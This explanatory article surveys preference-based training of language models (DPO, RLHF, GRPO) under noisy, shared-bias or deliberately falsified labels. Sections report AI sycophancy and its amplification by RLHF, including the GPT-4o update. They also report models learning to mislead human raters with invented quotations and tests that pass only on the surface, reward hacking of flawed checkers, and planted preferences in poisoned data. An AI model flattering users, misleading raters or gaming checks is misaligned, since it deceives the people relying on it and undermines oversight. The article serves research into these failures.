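With ε = 30%, a label to which the model assigns 90% probability gets 55% of its usual weight, and one to which it assigns 10% gets 12%. At ε = 50%, the pair has no effect, and above 50%, training reverses the label. The method alternates between improving the flip estimates and improving the language model. It first needs a warm-up period to train the estimator. In tests with 20% of labels flipped, skipping the warm-up reduced accuracy from 97–99% to 77–85%.

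FA-DPO can reverse labels without any trusted ones because it assumes, independently of the data, that the same standards of quality apply to every kind of pair. The model can then learn those standards where the labels are mostly right and detect a group of pairs whose labels contradict them. If people actually judge long answers by different standards, the method could treat their preferences as errors and reverse them.

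A model that orders preference pairs more accurately doesn't necessarily write better. On UltraFeedback with 10% of labels flipped, robust DPO ordered more pairs correctly than conservative DPO (65.9% against 62.6%), but its answers beat the SFT model's far less often (56.7% against 67.8%). According to slides from Google DeepMind, conservative DPO also models preferences well but does not always generate better text.

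FA-DPO improved the writing of larger models when 40% of UltraFeedback's labels were flipped. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate was 68.5% with FA-DPO and 56.1% with plain DPO, and Mistral-7B's was 59.0% and 35.4%. But the artificial flips suited FA-DPO, because they were generated with the same type of formula that it uses to estimate them. When Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback's original labels, with only the errors already there, FA-DPO had higher accuracy than plain DPO (73.1% against 68.2%) but almost the same win rate (66.9% against 67.0%).

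## What happens when cheap judges share the same mistakes?

When judges share a bias that favors the wrong answer, more labels only make the estimate of their biased preference more precise. Suppose answer A is one point better than answer B on the Bradley-Terry scale, so careful judges would choose A 73% of the time. B agrees with something the user said, and every cheap judge unknowingly adds two points to B's score for that. B then leads by one point and wins 73% of the comparisons. The standard error of that win rate would be about 4 percentage points with 100 labels and about 0.4 with 10,000, but B would come out ahead in both cases. If the cheap judges had instead flipped labels at random, at any rate below one half, A's lead would have shrunk but not reversed.

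### What a panel of judges is worth

An obvious remedy is to ask several judges and average their verdicts. How much this helps depends on whether they err on the same pairs. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes the ten worth about 3.5. At that correlation a hundred judges would be worth 4.6, and no number of them could be worth more than 4.8. The errors of the most accurate judges were even more strongly correlated, including those of judges from different companies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine came to about 2.2 independent votes and did not meaningfully beat its best single member.

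Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and a second type of automated judge. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined a reward model that, after training on HH-RLHF, still ranked 26% of the dataset's pairs against the human label. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with it both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed with it both times. The labels that both models rejected may be wrong, or the models may share a misconception, and we can't tell which from their agreement alone.

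### Weak demonstrations and weak comparisons together

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested how shared mistakes affect the whole training process. It used small models to supervise larger ones on three tasks with checkable results: GSM8K (maths problems), BIRD (writing database queries) and SaferPaca (following ordinary instructions and refusing unsafe ones).

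They split each training set in two. A small model was trained on the correct answers in one half and then wrote demonstrations for the other half. A second copy of the small model was trained as a judge on pairs containing a correct answer and a worse one from a partly trained version of the writer. The larger model was trained on the demonstrations with SFT. It then wrote six answers to each prompt, the small judge compared them in three pairs, and DPO trained the larger model on the 15% of comparisons about which the judge was most confident. They repeated the writing, judging and DPO for several rounds.

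The mistakes in this setup are systematic. A small model that handles a type of problem incorrectly will keep making the same error, and a judge built from that model could easily miss it.

SFT worked fairly well. In all four combinations of models and tasks, the larger model outperformed the small model whose answers it was trained on, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization. The larger model had probably learned much of the skill in pretraining, and even flawed demonstrations were enough to bring some of it out. But it also copied errors, and it performed much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations.

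DPO added little after that and sometimes made results worse. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for a 7B model supervised by a 2B model. It includes the noise-correcting losses that work against random flips, and iterative label refinement, the alternative Ye and colleagues propose.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
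| IPO | 36.0% | 35.7% | 35.0% | 34.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Conservative DPO slowed the decline, and robust DPO did slightly worse than no correction. Neither method can correct a mistake that the judge makes every time on one kind of problem. Filtering the comparisons did help. Plain DPO scored 36% after one round when only the most confident comparisons were kept, and 32% when all of them were used.

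### Too much freedom or too little

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to conflicting demands on the penalty β. With a small β, the model overoptimizes, changing enough to exploit the judge's mistakes. A large β prevents that, but it also prevents the large changes needed to correct the errors the model learned from the small model during SFT. With the small judge, only a narrow range of β improved the model, and only slightly.

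They then replaced the judge with an oracle that never chose wrongly because it checked answers against the correct ones. DPO now improved the model, and smaller values of β gave better results. DPO worked even though the starting model had been trained to copy flawed demonstrations, so the main obstacle was the small judge's labels.

Part of the problem remained when half the comparisons came from the oracle and half from the small judge. Ye and colleagues report that as the quality of the feedback fell, small values of β did worse, and DPO helped only when β was large enough. This is a weak result given that half the labels were perfect. If the small judge was wrong 40% of the time, only 20% of the mixed labels were wrong, and random flips at that rate require only about three times as much data. Shared mistakes may explain the result. If the small judge always picks the wrong answer on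 some kind of problem, half the mixed labels for that kind are right and half are wrong, so they give no information about which answer is better, however many labels there are.

### Iterative label refinement

Ye and colleagues' alternative uses the same cheap comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead of training the model on them directly. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each with SFT.
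2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts in the half it did not train on. A model tends to repeat the mistakes in its own training examples, so answers to unfamiliar prompts are more likely to be improvements.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration, leaving out pairs that are nearly the same, such as two maths solutions with the same result.
4. Where the judge prefers the new answer, put it in place of the old one. Replace at most 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the judge's most confident choices.
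5. Train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the revised dataset.

Starting fresh lets the model change a lot without inheriting the previous version's errors. After one round, refined models had moved much further from the original SFT model than DPO models had. A mistaken comparison also does limited damage because it adds only one bad demonstration to the dataset. By contrast, DPO can generalize a preference well beyond its examples, as when Geng and colleagues' model put nearly every word in bold, and it can do the same with a judge's mistaken preference.

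Ye and colleagues also ran DPO on comparisons between the model's answers and the original demonstrations, as in refinement, to check whether the choice of pairs explained the difference. Accuracy still fell, from 36.3% in the first round to 34.8% in the fourth. How they used the comparisons evidently mattered more than which answers they compared.

Refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of models and tasks, but replacing demonstrations with the model's new answers without having the judge compare them made results worse on every task. Ye and colleagues say the data improves as long as the judge is right more than half the time, but this is true only while the new answers are about as good as the old ones. Suppose 60 new answers correct an error and 40 introduce one. A judge who is right 60% of the time accepts 36 corrections and 16 new errors, a net gain of 20 correct answers. If only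 40 correct an error and 60 introduce one, the same judge accepts 24 of each and the data stops improving.

The gains were also modest. In the table, refinement peaked at 38.5% and then slipped. Each round takes about as much compute as two full runs of SFT, because it trains two models on half the data each and then a final model. When an oracle chose the replacements, the demonstrations became about as accurate as a model trained on correct answers, and sometimes more so, so most of the remaining shortfall came from the weak judge. Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, and leave open whether RLHF with a separate reward model would fail in the same way.

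The methods ranked similarly in a study with human workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, described a forest missing from maps, and another later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds on a 70B model, refinement improved steadily, while DPO with a small β rose quickly and then levelled off. But the workers seem to have compared answers well despite the time limits. Ye and colleagues note that the results most resemble their simulations with poor demonstrations and *reliable* comparisons, so the study is weak evidence about judges who share mistakes.

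### Why did pairs from two weak models work?

DPO failed here with a weak judge but succeeded in delta learning, which used no judge and followed the rule that the larger model's answer is better. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Geng and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | Two other models of different sizes | The model in training |
| Ranking | Always prefer the larger model's answer | A small model reads and compares the answers |
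| Starting model | 8B, trained on good demonstrations, 76.0% on GSM8K | 7B, trained on a 2B model's demonstrations, 35.9% after one round of DPO |
| Preference data | One fixed dataset | New answers and new labels each round |

The most important difference is probably how the pairs are ranked. The size rule prefers the larger model's answer whatever it contains, so it doesn't favor a mistake for being plausible. It is wrong when the smaller model's answer is better, and those cases may be scattered across many kinds of problem. A small judge's errors depend on the content. If it repeatedly prefers answers that use a faulty method, DPO makes that method more common, and the next round of pairs contains more of it. The size rule can produce a different shared error, because it rewards any habit of style that distinguishes the larger model's answers from the smaller model's.

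The source of the answers matters too. Two attempts by one model are often close in quality, so they are hard for the judge to compare, whereas answers from two models of different sizes differ in quality on average, even when nobody selects pairs for that difference. The judge was also trained on pairs of correct and clearly worse answers, but then had to compare two attempts by a larger model.

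The starting model seems to matter less, because oracle labels made DPO work even from the poor starting model. Still, a model that has learned from good demonstrations needs smaller corrections, so it can use a larger β. A direct test would be to label Geng and colleagues' pairs with Ye and colleagues' small judge.

Weak judges don't always fail. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) builds on work by Tao and Li (2025), who trained a weak language model on some labelled pairs and used it to label the rest. DPO on the model's labels sometimes matched or outperformed training on human labels. A weak judge trained on the right kind of pairs may be good enough, provided its remaining errors aren't all in the same direction.

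### Raters who reward agreement

People share mistakes too. A well-studied one is preferring answers that agree with the user. A model trained on such preferences can become sycophantic, meaning it endorses what users believe even when they are wrong.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens to such a preference when labels are unlimited. The reward model reproduces it, and training on that reward then magnifies it. In the simplest case, every answer that endorses a user's false belief earns the same reward, and every answer that corrects it earns another. RLHF then multiplies the odds of agreement by

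e^(gap/β)

where the gap is how much more reward agreement earns. Suppose the gap is half a point and the model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time before training. Afterwards it agrees 29% of the time with β = 1, 40% with β = 0.5 and 97% with β = 0.1. A mild bias in the labels can thus become a strong one in the model. If the model almost never agreed with the false belief to begin with, there is little to magnify.

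Shapira and colleagues show that the gap depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, not just on which answer wins more comparisons. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of pair and 1% of the time in the tenth. The average is then slightly negative, so the reward favours correction. A few pairs where raters almost unanimously reject the agreeing answer could outweigh many where they mildly prefer it.

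Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so the reward models were right on most of them. When the highest-scoring of several answers was chosen, increasing the number of answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward models were wrong and rarer on the others.

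One fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Applying this penalty requires a reliable detector of unwarranted agreement, and a model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Human raters' preference for agreement looks weaker when agreement with valid claims is counted separately from agreement with invalid ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to rate how far answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user's claims, and whether those claims were valid. The table shows the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

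| Pairs | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement concerned valid claims, where agreeing is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even these correct labels could lead a model to associate agreement in general with reward. The Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is more worrying. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as Arena users do. The figure is consistent with this conjecture, but the three datasets differ in too many ways to confirm it.

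AI judges can acquire the same leaning from their instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that made an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a 3B model with judges told either to emphasise or to play down each value. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the judges were told to emphasise the values than when they were told to play them down. This is a small effect given that the values were chosen to produce it, and values picked at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

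### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 a bias of this kind reached ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, completed on 25 April, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

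The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are easy to collect in large numbers but open to the same bias, since people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It calls this an early assessment and says that changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings.

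OpenAI's checks before release failed. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. That trial had the same weakness as the training signal, because users who reward agreement when they rate answers will also reward it when they try out a model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable numbers from users over a few experts' impressions and launched the model. It later said this was the wrong decision, and that it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the numbers are good.

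### Raters who can be persuaded

Raters can also all miss the same errors when those errors are hard to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge a model's work before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. The reward came from a reward model trained either on general preferences or on judgments of similar arguments. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests.

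| Task | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters' approval rose while true accuracy barely changed. After RLHF, the model invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and its wrong arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its programs became harder to read and passed the few simple tests that raters wrote, even when they failed more of the full set. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so their mistakes were not due to carelessness.

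How far this applies to ordinary RLHF is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that neither reward model received the story. The model in training saw only the opening, which in about 86–88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. Because neither it nor the reward models could tell which answers were true, it could learn little except how to persuade. Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward version with the full story, a newer model and other corrections, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, for which truncation affected about a third of the prompts.

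Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore best read as a measure of what RLHF can do when the reward doesn't distinguish true answers from plausible but false ones. That condition was an artefact here, but it could arise in practice when cheap raters judge work they lack the time or knowledge to check. Giving the judges the source material may then help more than hiring more judges.

### Deliberately false labels

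Sabotage is the extreme case of errors that share a direction, because someone chooses the direction. Random checks can easily miss it when the false labels all concern one subject. Suppose annotators falsify 600 labels about one company in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. An expert who checks 200 random pairs would see about one false label on average, and it would look like an ordinary mistake. There is a 30% chance that the expert would see none.

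Shapira and colleagues' amplification result applies to any trait that raises the learned reward, so training could magnify a planted preference as it does agreement. Corrections that assume a single flip rate also offer little protection against planted preferences. Limiting how many labels on one subject come from the same group helps more, as does comparing error rates by subject and by annotator as well as overall.

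## How does training on numerical rewards differ?

Reinforcement learning and DPO differ in three ways that people often conflate. The feedback can be scores or comparisons. The language model can learn from that feedback directly or through a separate reward model. It can also learn from its own new attempts or from a fixed set of answers. Developers can make each choice independently.

| Method | Feedback | Separate reward model? | Answers used in training |
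|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Comparisons | No | Usually fixed |
| RLHF | Comparisons | Yes | New attempts |
| Reinforcement learning with a checking program | Scores | No, the program scores each attempt | New attempts |
| Reward-model distillation | Comparisons | Yes | Fixed |
| DITTO | Comparisons | No | Demonstrations and new attempts |

When RLHF and DPO start from the same comparisons, any difference in their results must come from the reward model or from the new answers the model generates during RLHF. DPO and reinforcement learning with a checking program differ in both their feedback and their source of answers, so it is harder to tell why one does better.

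### Scores and comparisons

Suppose summary A deserves 3 points out of 5 and summary B deserves 4. A lenient rater adds a point to every score, and a harsh rater subtracts a point.

| | Summary A | Summary B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserved score | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Lenient rater | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Harsh rater | 2 | 3 | 1 |

If the lenient rater scores only A and the harsh rater scores only B, A gets 4 and B gets 3, so the worse summary gets the higher score. A comparison avoids this because one person judges both summaries, so any leniency or harshness that applies equally to both cancels out. Harshness would also average out over many scores if raters received answers at random, but not if strict experts scored all the expert answers and generous crowdworkers scored the rest.

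A judge's harshness also cancels out of numerical scores if training uses only the differences between scores from the same judge. The most common methods for reinforcement learning with a checking program do this by subtracting the average score of all attempts at a prompt from each attempt's score.

A comparison records which answer is better, but not how good either one is, so a pair that deserves 1 and 2 points gets the same label as one that deserves 4 and 5. With scores, a developer could drop the first pair or give it less weight. Large gaps in quality are also hard to measure with comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges choose the better answer 98.2% of the time when it leads by 4 points and 99.97% when it leads by 8, so a few dozen labels would probably look the same in both cases.

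This loss need not matter much if the aim is only to find the best behaviour. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, studied learning from a fixed set of recorded sequences of actions, where the feedback concerns whole sequences. Their algorithm fits a reward function to the feedback and then looks for behaviour that does well even under a pessimistic reading of the data. With scores, it fits the reward by minimising the squared error between predicted and actual scores. With comparisons, it uses the Bradley-Terry loss instead, and nothing else changes. In both cases, the guaranteed limit on how far the result falls short of the best behaviour shrinks in proportion to

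H² × √(C/n)

where H is the number of steps in a sequence, n is the number of scored sequences or compared pairs, and C is larger when the data rarely contains the steps that the best behaviour would take. Four times as much data therefore halves the limit with either kind of feedback. Comparisons add a constant factor, which could be large if most pairs are so unequal that the verdicts hardly vary. The proof also assumes that verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, which rules out a bias that all judges share. It doesn't compare RLHF with DPO, since both versions of the algorithm fit a reward first.

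The amount of detail in a score can matter more than the choice between scores and comparisons. Ren and Xie show that replacing a score for every step with one total score raises the data needed by about a factor of H, the number of steps in a sequence. A pass-or-fail score can require far more data. If a sequence passes only when every step succeeds, their worst case needs more than 262,000 recorded 20-step sequences to guarantee a success rate within 12.5 percentage points of the best possible. Almost none of the scores are informative, because nearly every recorded sequence fails.

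### What a reward model adds

DPO has no natural stopping point when each pair has only one label, as Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) show in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. DPO treats a single label as a 100% preference, which the Bradley-Terry model reaches only when the reward gap is infinite. Widening the gap therefore keeps lowering the loss, whatever the value of β. If five annotators had split four to one, the target would be 80%, and the loss would be lowest at a gap of 1.39.

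Fisch and colleagues assume that each answer has its own adjustable probability and that no answer appears in two pairs. They prove that the loss then approaches its minimum as the rejected answers' probabilities fall to zero, as long as the chosen answers keep some probability, however little. Nearly all the probability can therefore end up on answers that appear nowhere in the data. The penalty for straying from the reference model does not prevent this, although developers normally stop training long before it happens.

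A reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs. If annotators preferred the shorter summary in 80 of 100 similar pairs, a reward model that could not memorise each pair would learn a reward gap of about 1.39 in favour of shorter summaries. DPO also pools some evidence, because all answers depend on the same network. But a developer who trains a separate reward model can use a smaller network, stop its training early or check its scores before any language model learns from them.

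Fisch and colleagues' method, reward-model distillation, trains the language model to reproduce the reward model's gaps. Its loss for answers A and B is

[r(A) − r(B) − margin]²

where the margin is the same quantity as in DPO. If the reward model puts A ahead by 1.5, training widens a smaller margin and narrows a larger one, so it has a definite place to stop. Nobody needs to have compared A with B. A developer could train a reward model on 10,000 labelled pairs and then use it to score a million unlabelled ones.

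In theory, this gives the same result as RLHF without the model having to generate new answers during training. Fisch and colleagues proved that if the unlabelled pairs cover every possible answer, the language model with the lowest distillation loss also maximises the RLHF objective for that reward model. No real dataset covers every answer, so in practice the result still depends on which answers the dataset includes.

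Distillation also passes on the reward model's mistakes. To guard against them, Fisch and colleagues use several reward models and train the language model to improve on its starting point even according to the least favourable one. At least one of the reward models has to be good. If they differ too much, every change will score worse under at least one of them, and the language model will stay close to where it began. This pessimistic version did much better than DPO on biased preference data, though it would offer little protection if all the reward models had learned the same bias.

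### An early test with mixed answers

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) compared how weak answers affect RLHF and DPO, using a language model with only 160 million parameters and a large reward model in place of human judges. Each chosen answer in the high-quality dataset was the best of the language model's 16 attempts, while half of those in the mixed dataset were only the better of two. DPO did worse on the mixed data than on the high-quality data, but RLHF did about equally well on both. RLHF was not clearly better overall, since its reward was similar to DPO's.

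A likely reason is that the two methods use a weak chosen answer differently. DPO tends to make that answer more probable. The reward model learns only that the answer is better than another, and RLHF then uses its scores to find higher-scoring answers among the language model's new attempts.

Morimura and colleagues' filtered DPO adds a reward model to DPO but still uses a fixed dataset. Before each pass through the data, the language model writes its own answer to every prompt. If the reward model scores that answer above the pair's chosen answer, the method discards the pair. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on mixed-quality data did about as well as one trained with plain DPO on the high-quality data.

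They also tried a mixture closer to what a developer might have. A quarter of the answers came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which they treated as high quality, and a 2.8-billion-parameter SFT model wrote the rest. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's answers beat the SFT model's.

| Data | Plain DPO: reward | Filtered DPO: reward | Plain DPO: win rate | Filtered DPO: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
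| Helpfulness | 1.42 | 1.94 | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Harmlessness | 2.66 | 3.20 | 89.1% | 94.4% |

Filtered DPO never trains on the language model's new answers, so its success suggests that much of DPO's sensitivity comes from having no separate measure of answer quality. The evidence is limited because the language models were very small by current standards. The experiments also provide little evidence about wrong labels, because the large reward model that stood in for human judges labelled the generated pairs consistently.

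### Reinforcement learning needs some successes

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write a good answer before the reward can make good answers more common. Most open reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a prompt, and a program scores each one, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The method then gives each attempt an advantage:

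(its score − the group's average score) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one attempt in eight is right, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

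The table shows the chance that a group contains at least one right answer.

| Model's success rate | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |

If a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, more than nine in ten groups of eight attempts contain no right answer and are wasted. The model would need about 230 attempts to have a 90% chance of finding one right answer. If an expert has already written a right answer, preference training can use it from the first step. Preference training has this advantage only when its fixed dataset includes good answers.

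Preference training can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% makes useful groups of eight attempts, those with both successes and failures, about seven times as common. This may partly explain why Olmo 3 improved more from reinforcement learning after DPO than directly after SFT.

Another remedy is to give partial credit. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, trained models on long arithmetic problems whose answers had many decimal places. The models almost never got an answer exactly right, and pass-or-fail scores made training unstable. Wu and colleagues instead deducted up to half a point for the absolute error and up to half a point for the relative error. If the right answer is 100, then 100.5 scores 0.75, 110 scores 0.45 and 500 scores 0. Attempts in the same group then get different scores, so the model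 can learn from near misses.

New attempts have an advantage once the model succeeds often enough, because the feedback then addresses its current mistakes, while fixed pairs may correct mistakes it no longer makes. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert says DPO can produce a good model but is limited by its dataset's coverage and has a slightly lower ceiling than reinforcement learning. Liquid AI combined the two approaches, training its LFM2 models with a form of DPO on partly fresh data before a final stage of reinforcement learning.

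### When the scores are wrong

Random errors in scores have much the same effect as random flips in preference labels. Let ρ₊ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and ρ₋ the share of right answers that it rejects. Right answers then earn 1 − ρ₋ on average and wrong ones earn ρ₊, so the difference is

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

If a checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, J is 0.6, and the useful signal is 60% of its full strength. If both error rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor as for preference labels. In theory, the model still learns when J is between 0 and 1, but more slowly than with a perfect checker. It drifts when J is 0 and gets worse when J is negative.

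Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards in *Checking the Checkers* and found that the structure of the errors matters more than how common they are.

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards reversed on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% without errors |
| Rewards reversed on 50% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B | No learning |
| Rewards reversed on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Collapse |
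| Checker accepts any answer containing "python" | Arithmetic accuracy of 0.6%, against 85.6% without the error |
| AI judge accepts stock openings as full answers | 94% of answers became "Thought Process:" |
| Program tests miss some mistakes | Higher training scores, no change in true accuracy |

Llama-3.1-8B collapsed even though J was still 0.4, which shows the limits of the theory. The kind of error also matters. In one experiment, a model scored 20.8 with no errors. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of right answers and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones.

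Some scoring errors become much more dangerous when a model learns from new attempts. Suppose a checker accepts any answer that contains a certain word, and 1% of answers contain it. In a fixed dataset, this mistake affects at most 1% of the scores. In reinforcement learning, answers with the word get more reward, so the model uses it more often and the checker makes more mistakes. Eventually the word may appear in nearly every answer. A low error rate before training is therefore weak evidence that a checker is safe to train against.

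The model has to find such a flaw before exploiting it. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rewarded a trigger only half the time, and the model did not learn to use the trigger. The incomplete program tests in the table also did limited harm, because the share of wrong programs they accepted didn't grow during training.

### Training on wrong answers

The most surprising results come from rewards that have little or nothing to do with whether an answer is correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

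| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The right answer | +29.1 points |
| The starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the starting model often gave | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 |

Many of the "wrong" answers were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of them by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had not recognised the same answer written in a different form. A fuller check with GPT-5 removed 16.4% of the data. A model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for format. Several modified versions of GRPO, including one designed to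 correct for noise, did no better than plain GRPO when half the answers were wrong.

Flipping a preference label always rewards the worse answer. When a program checks answers against a wrong reference, however, right answers get no reward, and wrong answers get one only if they match the reference's mistake. If the model rarely makes that mistake, most groups contain no reward. If the reference came from the model's own common mistakes, as here, training reinforces them. The standard corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right, so they cannot detect this pattern.

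Human annotators' mistakes also harm training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 of BIRD's database-query examples, found errors in 62% of them, and corrected them. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. Correcting the examples improved accuracy more than any change they tried to the algorithm.

### Why can random rewards help?

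Random rewards do not favour right answers over wrong ones, so the gain must come from the model or the training method. Shao and colleagues found that before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training, even with random rewards, about 90% of answers contained code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%, which is about 8 of the 21 points gained. More frequent use of code can therefore explain only part of the gain.

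A later version of *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far each update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%. The limit for a token at 85% would be 102%, so the rule never stops it from rising. Random updates could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this effect is too weak to teach the model anything useful, though it does make answers less varied. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. Their explanation is that a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so random training does less damage. This helps explain why strong models don't get much worse with random rewards, but it is less convincing as an explanation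 of why they improve.

Memorisation probably explains much of Qwen's gain. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems published after Qwen's release, Qwen's rate fell to zero. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random rewards gave unstable results. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's MATH-500 score before training was much higher without the standard chat format, so part of the apparent gain came from adapting to that format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised answers to particular layers of the network.

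But memorisation isn't the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and two versions of OLMo 2. One version was saved at the end of general pretraining, and the other slightly later, after some training on more specialised data. Both learned from the same written answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per combination.

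| Who wrote the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

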